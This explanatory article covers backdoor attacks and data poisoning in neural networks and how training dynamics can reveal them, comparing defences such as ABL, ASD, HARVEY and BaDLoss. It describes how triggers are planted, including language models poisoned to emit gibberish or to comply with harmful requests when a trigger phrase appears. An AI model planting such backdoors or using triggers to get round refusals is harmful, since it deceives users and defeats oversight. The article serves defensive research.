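# Detecting backdoors and poisoned training data through training dynamics

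## What is a backdoor, and what can be observed while a network learns one?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network, usually by adding or altering training examples, which is called data poisoning. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger (a pattern, word or phrase the attacker chose), and then it does what the attacker wants. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack for image classifiers. The researchers' street-sign classifier mistook a real stop sign for a speed-limit sign after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it.

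Most early work on detection looked at the poisoned data or the finished network. Another approach looks at training dynamics, which are the changes in the network's losses, weights, internal structure and behaviour during training. Researchers hope these changes will reveal which examples are poisoned or when the network learned the backdoor.

The example used throughout is CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and airplanes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. An attacker takes 2,500 training images that don't show airplanes, puts a small white square in the corner of each, and changes each label to "airplane". The square is the trigger, and the answer "airplane" is the target behaviour. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, is 2,500 out of 50,000, or 5%.

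Researchers still use this old set-up. *TARE* (2026), a paper on the drawbacks of backdoor defences, poisons CIFAR-10 this way at rates of 5% and 10%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, uses poisoning rates from 10% down to 0.1%, which is 50 images.

To test the attack, the attacker adds the square to test images and measures the share that the network calls airplanes. This share is the attack success rate (ASR). The measurement should exclude real airplanes, because a network without the backdoor would call them airplanes too. That leaves 9,000 test images, so an ASR of 95% means that the network calls 8,550 of them airplanes.

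### How the patch becomes a rule

A network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Given an image, it outputs a probability for each class. The loss measures how badly that output fits the label. For classifiers, it is usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the labelled class. An untrained network that gives ten classes equal probability has $p = 0.1$ and a loss of about 2.3. At $p = 0.99$, the loss is about 0.01.

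Training repeats one short procedure. The program draws a batch of, say, 128 images and computes their average loss $L$. It then computes the gradient, which states for every weight how $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves all the weights a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After 391 steps the program has gone through all 50,000 images once, which is called an epoch. Training usually runs for many epochs. The program occasionally saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

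This procedure treats poisoned and clean images the same way. At a 5% poisoning rate, a batch holds about six patched images on average. Suppose one of them is a dog labelled "airplane". The gradient step strengthens the link between "airplane" and everything the network detects in that image, including the fur, the grass and the white square. But the training set still has about 4,700 clean dog images and fewer than 300 patched ones, and training on the clean images undoes the link between fur and "airplane". Almost nothing undoes the link between the square and "airplane", because every image with the square has that label. Over many steps, this link grows until the square outweighs the rest of the image in the network's prediction.

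Gu and colleagues looked for this rule inside their networks. In one that read handwritten digits, some of the first-layer filters (small pattern detectors) responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the street-sign network, perhaps because signs and stickers appear there at many sizes and angles. However, its last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. To test these neurons' role, Gu and colleagues multiplied their input weights by 20 and then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the change. Accuracy on clean signs fell less, from 74.9% to 68.3%, which indicates that these neurons were responsible for much of the backdoor's effect.

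A network can also learn a looser rule than the attacker intended. Wu and colleagues found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch in the top left corner also responded to a patch in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner.

### What there is to record

An observer can log the loss of every image, the gradients, the weights at each checkpoint, and each checkpoint's answers to test inputs. Wu and colleagues tracked clean and poisoned images separately, logging losses, gradient sizes, and "forgetting events", in which the network gets an image right in one epoch and wrong in the next. They could plot the two groups separately because they had planted the poison themselves, but a defender has 50,000 unlabelled curves and has to work out which group each belongs to. Much of the work on this problem starts from the observation that networks often learn poisoned examples faster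 than clean ones.

The average loss, which most people watch during training, is a poor way to detect a backdoor. If the loss on all 2,500 patched images suddenly dropped from 2.3 to 0.1 while the loss on every other image stayed the same, the average over the training set would fall by only 0.11. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally for studying models as snapshots of a process. It cites evidence that smooth total loss curves can hide abrupt gains in particular skills, which show up only when the loss is split by type of example. A backdoor is such a skill, but the defender doesn't know how to split the examples to reveal it.

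### Why test accuracy does not show a backdoor

Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so they don't activate the planted rule. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without a backdoor, and in some cases slightly below it. When the attack targeted a single digit, the networks gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.91% of images with the trigger.

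On CIFAR-10, a larger drop in clean accuracy can still go unnoticed. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports 91.32% clean accuracy and an ASR of 95.03% for the patch attack at a 10% poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues report 93.65% clean accuracy for the same type of network trained normally. The 2.3-point gap looks informative only to someone who has the unpoisoned figure for comparison. Another common architecture in the same benchmark reaches 92.09% without poison.

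Holding back part of the training data as a test set does not help either. If the attacker poisoned the data before the split, the test set also contains patched dog images labelled "airplane", and the test counts a backdoored network as correct when it classifies them as airplanes.

### Poison with correct labels, and poison in text

In the running example, anyone who looks at a patched dog labelled "airplane" can see that the label is wrong. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls attacks of this kind dirty-label attacks and distinguishes them from clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label. A clean-label attacker would put the square only on airplanes. This attack is harder to make work because the network can already recognise an airplane from its wings, so the square adds little.

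*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) overcame this by first distorting the images to make their real content harder to learn from. With 75 such images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set), the ASR passed 50% for half of the classes. Without the distortion, poisoning fewer than 300 images had no useful effect. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) still describes clean-label attacks as generally weaker, needing more poison for a lower ASR. A defender can't find these images by checking them against their labels, but the images still have to influence training for the attack to work.

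Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of a class label. The loss on a document is the average of $-\ln p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch on text that included a few hundred poisoned documents. Each had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The models wrote normally until the phrase appeared, and then produced gibberish.

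In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The ASR in this experiment is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model complies with. The researchers also tried phrases that resembled the trigger, to check that the model responded to the exact phrase and not to anything unusual.

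A text trigger can be a rare token such as "cf", a whole sentence, a particular sentence structure, or even a prompt written in mock-Shakespearean English, as Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*. For text, the absolute number of poisoned examples needs to be reported alongside the poisoning rate. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor, although they made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

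### Three different detection questions

"Backdoor detection" can mean finding the poisoned examples in a training set, finding when during training the network learned them, or deciding whether a finished network has a backdoor. A good result on one of these tasks may be of little use for the others, partly because they require the defender to have access to different things.

To find poisoned examples, the defender needs the training data. A method based on training dynamics also needs per-example losses, which the defender can log during training or compute afterwards, with extra computation, by running the data through saved checkpoints. Some methods also need a trusted clean set, made up of examples that someone has verified, as a reference for normal behaviour. In tests of defences that repair a poisoned model, the defender is usually given a clean set equal to 5% of the training data,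 according to *TARE*. For CIFAR-10, that means someone must verify 2,500 images.

Checkpoints can show when the network absorbed the poison, but only to within 1,000 steps if the program saved one every 1,000 steps. The direct method is to measure the ASR at every checkpoint, which requires knowing the trigger. Souly and colleagues could do this because they had chosen the trigger phrase. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden change in the losses of some group of examples or in the network's internal structure.

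Someone who downloads a trained network has to judge the finished model without having seen its training. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, concentrated on this case and left the search for poisoned data largely outside its scope. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to detect a backdoor: looking for statistical oddities in the weights, and working backwards to an input pattern that acts like a trigger. False alarms were a major problem throughout. A network that keeps getting one class wrong may have a backdoor or may simply be badly trained, and these look much alike from the outside.

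Training data can contain poison without producing a working backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw no successful backdoor when they used only 100 poisoned documents. A perfect search of their training data would have found the poison, even though a perfect test of the finished models would have found no working backdoor.

### How to score a detector

Suppose a defender treats a low loss early in training as a sign of poison, and flags every image with a loss below 0.5 in a set of ten. Four are poisoned, with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.4. Six are clean, with losses of 0.2, 1.0, 1.1, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0. The defender therefore flags two poisoned images and one clean one.

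| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged examples that are poisoned | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Recall | Share of poisoned examples that the detector flags | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| False-positive rate | Share of clean examples that the detector flags | 1 of 6, or 17% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random poisoned example looks more suspicious than a random clean one | 19 of 24 pairs, or 0.79 |

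All of these measures except AUROC depend on the cut-off. If the defender instead flags every image with a loss below 1.05, recall rises to 75%, but precision falls to 60% and the false-positive rate doubles to 33%. AUROC stays at 0.79 because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the fraction of all pairs of one poisoned and one clean image in which the poisoned image has the lower loss. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5.

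TrojAI switched to AUROC as its main measure because its earlier measure penalized confident mistakes very heavily. Teams were spending much of their time adjusting their detectors' reported probabilities, even though the detectors could already distinguish models with backdoors from clean ones fairly well. TrojAI scored whole models, roughly half of which had backdoors. An AUROC of 0.9 there means something quite different from an AUROC of 0.9 over the images in one training set, where perhaps one in a thousand is poisoned. When poison is that rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections, and the AUROC does not reflect this.

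## Are poisoned examples learned faster than clean ones?

Much of the work on detecting poisoned examples from their losses goes back to one experiment. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, one at a time. They trained a small image classifier on each poisoned set and plotted its average loss on the poisoned images and on the clean ones.

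In all nine runs, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean images during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the poisoned loss was close to zero after two epochs, while the clean loss was still falling gradually. The poisoned loss fell more slowly for the other three attacks, SIG, FC and LBA. SIG is a clean-label attack that overlays a wave pattern on the images, while FC and LBA target the network's internal representation of an image. All three still had an attack success rate above 88%.

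Li and colleagues argued that attackers can't easily avoid this pattern, because an attack with a hard-to-learn trigger either fails or needs many more poisoned examples. In their plots, the loss fell faster for stronger attacks, and for the BadNets patch it fell faster at a 10% poisoning rate than at 5% or 1%.

Li and colleagues mention a 2019 paper by Shen and Sanghavi that found the opposite order, with networks more accurate on clean examples early in training, but point out that it covered only simple BadNets attacks.

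### A toy model

A small calculation shows why the poisoning rate matters so much. It is an illustration with invented settings, not a description of a real network. Suppose a logistic model has to decide whether an image shows an airplane. It outputs the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w s + (\text{everything else in the image})$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the white square is present and 0 if it isn't, $w$ is the weight on the square, and $z$ is the logit. A logit of 0 gives $p = 0.5$, and a logit of 3 gives $p = 0.95$.

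Clean images have $s = 0$, so they don't affect $w$ at all. Only the poisoned images do, and they make up a share $\rho$ of the data. On average, one training step therefore changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \eta \, \rho \, (1-p) \, s$$

The residual, $1-p$, measures how far the prediction falls short of the label "airplane". With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, batches of 128, the residual held at 0.5 and the rest of the image ignored, $w$ grows by 0.005 per step at 10% poisoning. It reaches 3 after 600 steps, or about one and a half epochs on CIFAR-10. At 0.1% poisoning it needs 60,000 steps, or about 153 epochs. In both cases, the model has by then processed 7,680 poisoned images, counting repeats. The growth of $w$ here depends on the absolute number of poisoned images processed rather than the poisoning rate, much as in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues.

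Holding the residual at 0.5 is a simplification. In practice it would shrink as $w$ grows, which would make both times longer by a factor of about 3.7 but leave their ratio at 100.

Suppose an ordinary feature, such as blue sky, appears in 10% of the images, and 60% of those images are airplanes while the rest are mostly birds and ships. The airplanes push the weight on blue sky up and the other images push it down. The net effect is the same as if 2% of the training set pushed it up and nothing pushed it down, so this weight takes 3,000 steps to reach 3. The weight on the square reaches 3 sooner than that at 10% poisoning (600 steps) but later at 1% (6,000 steps). In this model, poisoned examples have an advantage because they all push the weight in the same direction, but they lose it when there are too few of them.

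### Why a low-loss filter fails

Li and colleagues explain why deleting the images with the lowest losses after, say, five epochs is ineffective, even though poisoned images have such low losses early on. Their curves show averages, and some poisoned images still have a high loss when the average is near zero. This filter would miss those images, and two of the attacks, Trojan and Dynamic, can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer doesn't help either, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too.

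Li and colleagues measured the overlap. They trained a model normally for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets poison, then took the 1% of images with the lowest losses. Only 26% of these were poisoned, or 130 out of 500, compared with the 50 expected from a random pick. The poisoned share was 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, but 89% on a set of German traffic signs.

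### How Anti-Backdoor Learning works

Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), changes the loss function so that the clean images can't catch up. For the first 20 epochs, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell\,\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one example, $\gamma$ is a threshold of 0.5, and the average runs over the whole training set. LGA stands for local gradient ascent. While an image's loss is above 0.5, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Once the loss drops below 0.5, which means the network gives the label a probability above about 61%, the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up.

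The losses of clean images therefore hover around the threshold. According to Li and colleagues, the losses of poisoned images fall so fast that they end up well below it.

At epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest losses. In the same BadNets test, the precision of this isolated set rose from 26% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and was also 100% on the other two datasets. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 gave the same result. Recall is low by design. On CIFAR-10, the isolated set contains 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images, or 10%.

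This means that deleting the isolated images would achieve very little. When Li and colleagues deleted them and retrained the network from scratch, the ASR was still 100%, because 4,500 poisoned images remained in the data. ABL instead uses the isolated images to undo the backdoor. After the first 20 epochs, the network trains normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover its accuracy, and it learns the backdoor thoroughly in the process. In the last 20 epochs, with a much smaller learning rate, training minimizes

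$$L_{\text{GGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell]$$

The minus sign means that training now raises the loss on the isolated images (GGA stands for global gradient ascent). All poisoned images link the same trigger to the same class, so weakening that link on 500 of them also weakens it for the others.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the mean ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%. Mean accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%. The best older defence in the comparison left a mean ASR of 20.40%, even though it had 5% of the training data as a trusted clean set and ABL had none. ABL did less well against some attacks, with an ASR of 16.23% for Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and 29.81% for CBA, which builds its trigger by combining ordinary image content.

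ABL cannot detect whether a dataset is poisoned, because it isolates 1% of the images either way. On an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, ABL reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 89.12% with normal training to 88.41%.

### What the gradients show

For BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues repeated the loss measurements with a larger network and varied the poisoning rate and trigger strength. In most cases the loss on poisoned images again fell much faster than on clean ones, and a higher poisoning rate or a stronger trigger made it fall even faster.

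They also measured how well the gradients of different examples agree. For each weight, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio is the square of the mean gradient across examples, divided by the variance. It is high when most examples push the weight in the same direction. This ratio stayed higher for poisoned images than for clean ones over a long stretch of training, and the poisoned images also had larger gradients. Once the network had learned a poisoned image, it rarely forgot it. These results fit the toy model, in which every poisoned example pushes $w$ the same way.

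A large gradient is still an unreliable sign of poison. With more poison or a stronger trigger, the poisoned images had smaller gradients and a lower signal-to-noise ratio. Wu and colleagues believe this is because the network learns such images so easily, and an example with almost no loss has almost no gradient. The most heavily poisoned datasets can therefore have the weakest gradient signal, depending on when the defender measures it.

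In some BadNets runs, however, the training loss on patched images was no lower than on clean images, yet the ASR on test images was far higher than the clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues suspect that data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images during training, is the cause. A crop can cut off a small patch in the corner, leaving a dog labelled "airplane" with no trigger, and the network can fit that example only by memorizing the image. The test images keep their patches, so the backdoor still works on them.

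If that explanation is correct, Li and colleagues measured their loss curves under conditions that favour a clear gap. They switched augmentation off when they ran the attacks, because it weakens backdoors, but most people who train image classifiers use augmentation.

### Splitting the data repeatedly

ABL selects suspected poisoned examples only once, at epoch 20. Gao, Bai and colleagues argued in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (CVPR 2023) that mistakes in this selection are hard to correct later. ABL also unlearns any clean images selected by mistake, which harms the model. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was about 94% without a defence. With ABL, it fell to 84.1% under WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, and to 82.7% under Refool, which adds a fake reflection.

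Their alternative, the adaptively splitting dataset-based defense (ASD), sorts the images into a clean pool and a polluted pool and updates both at every epoch. The network trains on the clean pool with labels and on the polluted pool without them. It can still learn about images in general from a patched dog image, but without the false label it can't learn from that image to link the square to "airplane".

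For the first 60 epochs, the clean pool grows slowly. It starts with 100 verified images, ten per class, and ASD adds the images with the lowest losses in each class. A low loss is a sign of a clean image here, the reverse of what it means in ABL. The network has been learning mostly from correct labels, so it classifies a patched dog as a dog, and the label "airplane" gives a high loss. From epoch 60 to 90, ASD fills the clean pool with the half of the dataset that has the lowest losses.

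Some difficult clean images also have high losses at this point, so the size of the loss doesn't separate them from the poisoned images. In the last 30 epochs, ASD separates them by how fast their losses fall. It makes a temporary copy of the network, trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with all its labels, and records how much the loss on each image drops. Gao and colleagues found that the losses on poisoned images dropped to about zero in that epoch, much faster than those on difficult clean images. ASD puts the images with the smallest drops in the clean pool and discards the copy.

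This last stage uses the fast-learning observation more directly than ABL does, because it measures the change in loss instead of the loss at a single point. Without this stage, clean accuracy reached only about 80%.

With a poisoning rate of 5% for most attacks, the two methods compared as follows on CIFAR-10, averaged over six attacks:

| | No defence | ABL | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
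| Clean accuracy | 94.2% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Training time | not given | 3,200 seconds | 9,990 seconds |

The main gain is in accuracy, but training takes about three times as long. Gao and colleagues searched for ABL's best settings for each attack, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the attack, so ABL would probably do worse in practice than the table shows.

ASD also depends on its 100 verified images. It still worked when up to three of them were poisoned. With four, the ASR jumped to 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for a clean-label attack, though two other attacks still failed.

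### Later tests of the claim

In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) retested ABL against six attacks, most of them at 10% poisoning. On the small network that Li and colleagues used, the mean ASR was 5.54%, in line with the original result. On ResNet-18, a larger network, the mean was 11.23%, and WaNet still succeeded 55.81% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, ABL stopped five of the attacks almost completely but had no effect on Blend, whose ASR was 99.99%. Blend therefore accounted for almost all of the 16.95% mean on that dataset.

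Zhao and Wressnegger agree that networks generally learn poisoned images more easily, but they point out that some clean images end up with equally low losses, so no fixed cut-off can divide the dataset precisely. Their method, HARVEY, trains a network to be as backdoored as possible and then uses it to find the poison. It first trains a network normally for 20 epochs and takes the half of the images with the lowest losses. It then trains a new network on that half and makes it unlearn the other half. The new network fits the poison better than the clean images, so it splits the dataset more cleanly, and the next round starts from that split. The split stabilizes after about ten rounds.

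To split the images, HARVEY uses a different loss:

$$L_{\text{RCE}} = C\,(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the label and $C$ is a constant. Unlike $-\ln p$, this loss has an upper limit, so the midpoint $C/2$ (where $p = 0.5$) is a natural cut-off that needs no tuning.

HARVEY kept the ASR below 2% in every setting that Zhao and Wressnegger report for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. It does this by flagging many images, including clean ones. For the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, recall was 100% and precision 55.69%, so it discarded roughly 4,000 clean images along with the 5,000 poisoned ones. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.80% without a defence to 93.34%. The 10% poisoning rate also helps at the start, because up to a fifth of the first low-loss half can be poisoned. At a rate of 0.3%, that share can't exceed 0.6%, and the new network would have little poison to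 learn from.

Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, tested a poisoning rate of 0.3%, or 150 images. They also tested an attack with cover images, which contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the running example, a cover image would be a patched dog labelled "dog". These images push the weight on the square back down. In the toy model, adding 5% cover images to 10% poison raises the time to reach a logit of 3 from 600 steps to 1,200.

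For comparison, Guo and colleagues built a detector on the opposite assumption, that the network learns clean images first. This detector, label consistency verification (LCV), starts from 100 verified images. It assigns each training image to the class that it most resembles inside the network, and flags the image if this class differs from its label. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR without defence | Recall of ABL | Recall of LCV |
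|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner pattern | 5% | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| Corner pattern | 0.3% | 99% | 2% | 5% |
| Blended pattern with cover images | 5% | 82% | 0% | 98% |
| Blended pattern with cover images | 0.3% | 51% | 0% | 95% |
| Clean-label, high-frequency noise | 5% | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Clean-label, high-frequency noise | 0.3% | 70% | 1% | 0% |

The corner pattern at 0.3% is the hardest result to reconcile with Li and colleagues' argument. The attack worked almost perfectly with 150 images, so the network must have learned the trigger well. Yet ABL, which flagged 5% of the dataset in this test, found only 2% of the poison, less than the roughly 5% that random flagging would have found. LCV also found very little, 5%, though flagging as many images at random would have found only about 2%. The network may have learned the poisoned images at about the same time as the clean ones, so they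 stood out neither as early nor as late.

Poison can be detected whether the network learns it before or after the clean examples, but a defender doesn't know in advance which will happen. Guo and colleagues therefore combined LCV with a second check that flags images whose internal representations in the network are far from those of the verified images. The combination found at least 86% of the poison in each of the six cases, with a false-positive rate of about 3%. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, that means about 1,500 false alarms in a dataset with 150 poisoned images. BaDLoss instead compares whole loss trajectories and doesn't assume that the poison is learned first.

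Guo and colleagues may have made ABL look worse by running it for 10 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01, whereas Li and colleagues used 20 epochs and a rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. However, Wu and colleagues found a similarly abrupt failure on the label-consistent attack. All 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were at 5%. Li and colleagues, though, had reported that ABL removed a version of this attack at only 1% poisoning, on a smaller network. The poisoning rate at which early losses stop being useful depends on the trigger, the network and the training settings.

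The number of target classes also matters. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports a rapid early drop only when the attack has a single target class.

Attempts to design triggers that networks learn slowly have been less successful. Gao and colleagues optimized a trigger on a clean network so that its gradients would be small. Its ASR was 99.8% without a defence but only 1.4% against ASD, probably because the trigger didn't have the same effect on a different network. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that relies on early learning, in which a side branch of the network is supposed to absorb the poison before the main branch does. An attack designed to keep the poison out of the side branch appeared to work when the researchers prepared it, but when they ran the defence, the side branch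 still absorbed the poison early.

### Language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted backdoors that make a language model switch to French or German. Leaving aside cases in which a model didn't learn the backdoor, 50 steps of continued pretraining were enough to plant it reliably. Each step covered 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so 50 steps amount to about 210 million tokens. The result shows that a language model can learn a backdoor quickly, but not that it learns the backdoor before comparable clean text.

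Low loss may also be the wrong sign of poisoning to look for in text. In the gibberish attack of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents end in random tokens, which no model can predict. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, a model that hasn't memorized the documents can't have an average loss on those tokens below $\ln 100{,}000$, or about 11.5, which is the loss of an untrained model. A model could therefore learn the backdoor perfectly while the poisoned documents still had some of the highest losses in the dataset.

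Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that language models and an image classifier may fail to learn a backdoor when fine-tuned only on a small set of poisoned examples, but can learn it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples all contain the trigger, so on their own they don't show the model how to behave without it. With only poisoned examples, the weight on the trigger in the logistic model above would receive the same gradient as a constant added to every logit. Clean examples push the constant back down, which ties the behaviour to the trigger.

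In the toy model, clean data only competed with the poison, but here it helps the backdoor form. A low loss on the poisoned examples also doesn't prove that a backdoor exists yet, because a model that gives the attacker's answer to every prompt, with or without the trigger, fits those examples just as well.

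## Can a whole loss trajectory reveal poison that early loss misses?

ABL uses the losses at one point in training and assumes that the lowest ones belong to poisoned images. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped both restrictions. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with seven attacks, one at a time, and plotted the average loss of the poisoned and clean images over training. The two curves differed for every attack, but the network learned some attacks faster than the clean data and others more slowly. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack that uses an optimized trigger, the poisoned images had a higher loss than the clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss after that.

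The order can reverse for a single trigger as the poisoning rate changes. One of the seven attacks blends a faint pattern of random noise into the whole image. At a low poisoning rate the network learns these images more slowly than clean ones, and at a high enough rate it learns them faster. The toy model likewise learns the white square before blue sky at 10% poisoning, but after it at 1%.

Some earlier defences assumed that poisoned data is the easiest to learn, while others assumed that it is harder to learn because it is an anomaly that conflicts with natural features. Alex and colleagues' method, BaDLoss (Backdoor Detection via Loss Dynamics), treats both unusually easy and unusually hard images as suspicious, because it checks only whether the losses on an image develop like those on images known to be clean.

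### How BaDLoss scores an image

The defender needs 250 verified images, which stay in the training set as reference points, or probes. The idea comes from Metadata Archaeology via Probe Dynamics, an earlier technique that sorts training examples into types by their loss trajectories.

The network trains for 30 epochs on the whole dataset, and the program records the loss on every image after each epoch. The average loss sometimes jumps, especially when the data contains several attacks, so BaDLoss ignores any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the mean loss of the last three epochs it kept. The remaining losses for each image form its trajectory $s_i$, which has up to 30 numbers.

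The score of image $i$ is

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{g \,\in\, N_{50}(i)} \ln\big(\lVert s_i - g \rVert_2 + \epsilon\big)$$

Here $N_{50}(i)$ is the set of the 50 trusted trajectories closest to $s_i$, and the double bars denote Euclidean distance, computed across epochs. The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Comparing an image with its 50 nearest probes, rather than all 250, allows for variation among clean images. An image that is hard to learn can still pass if some of the trusted images were equally hard.

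BaDLoss then deletes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

Suppose there are only three epochs and three trusted images, with losses of (2.0, 1.2, 0.6), (1.8, 1.0, 0.6) and (2.1, 1.6, 1.2), and that the score uses the two nearest:

| Image | Losses | Two smallest distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean image | 1.9, 1.1, 0.5 | 0.17 and 0.17 | −3.51 |
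| Poison learned quickly | 0.6, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.62 and 1.88 | 1.11 |
| Poison learned slowly | 2.3, 2.2, 2.0 | 1.02 and 1.75 | 0.58 |
| Poison that starts high and ends low | 2.6, 1.5, 0.1 | 0.84 and 1.07 | −0.11 |

A filter for low losses would find only the quickly learned poison after the first epoch. After the third epoch it would also find the image in the last row, but it would never find the slowly learned poison. BaDLoss ranks all three above the clean image. However, it also flags difficult clean images, because slow learning raises an image's score. A blurred but correctly labelled photograph with losses of 2.2, 2.1 and 1.9 would score 0.32, higher than one of the poisoned images.

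Recording 15 epochs of losses for ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs, takes only 72 MB of storage. The main overhead is the first training run, which adds 30 epochs to the 100 that the final network needs on CIFAR-10.

### One attack, and seven at once

Most tests of defences use one attack at a time. Alex and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for data collected from the internet, which several attackers may have poisoned, and they also tested all the attacks together. On CIFAR-10, each attack poisoned between 25 and 1,500 images, and together they poisoned about 8% of the dataset. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes of very unequal size, six attacks together poisoned about 10% of the images.

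| Test | ASR, no defence | ASR, BaDLoss | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one attack at a time | 79.20% | 4.02% | 91.89% | 85.05% |
| CIFAR-10, seven at once | 81.12% | 7.98% | 91.76% | 88.43% |
| GTSRB, one attack at a time | 74.41% | 32.70% | 97.63% | 94.65% |
| GTSRB, six at once | 89.24% | 10.29% | 97.09% | 94.75% |

Each attack success rate (ASR) is a mean over the attacks. When seven attacks ran at once on CIFAR-10, only the sinusoid attack, which Li and colleagues call SIG, kept an ASR above 10%. Its ASR fell from 45.36% to 33.52%.

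Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 6.8 points with one attack and by 3.3 points with seven. One likely reason is that BaDLoss always deletes 20,000 images. With one attack, nearly all of these have to be clean, whereas with seven, up to 4,000 can be poisoned.

The single-attack result on GTSRB is much weaker. Two attacks kept an ASR above 60%, and one of them, the sinusoid attack, did slightly better with BaDLoss (60.70%) than without it (56.95%). The mean ASR of 32.70% includes the single-pixel attack, which never worked on its own in this dataset. Without that attack, the mean is 39.2%, compared with 89.1% for an undefended network. Neural Cleanse, an older method that reconstructs possible triggers from the trained network, reduced the mean ASR to 9.72% in the same test and lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy.

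BaDLoss oddly did better on GTSRB against six attacks than against one, and the paper doesn't explain why. Chance may be part of the reason, as the paper reports two very different ASRs for the random-noise attack on CIFAR-10 at the same 40% setting. The ASR was 6.16% in the main results with seven attacks, but 29.69% in a separate comparison of cut-offs. That difference alone raises the mean ASR from 7.98% to 11.35%.

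Neural Cleanse had no effect on GTSRB when all six attacks were present. It looks for a class that stands out from the others, and no class stands out when many of them have a backdoor. One attack can also make another more effective. The single-pixel attack had an ASR of 1% alone but 93.11% alongside other attacks. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) suggested in an earlier version of *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* that the network had learned from a larger patch in the same corner to pay attention to that part of the image.

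### How much depends on deleting 40%

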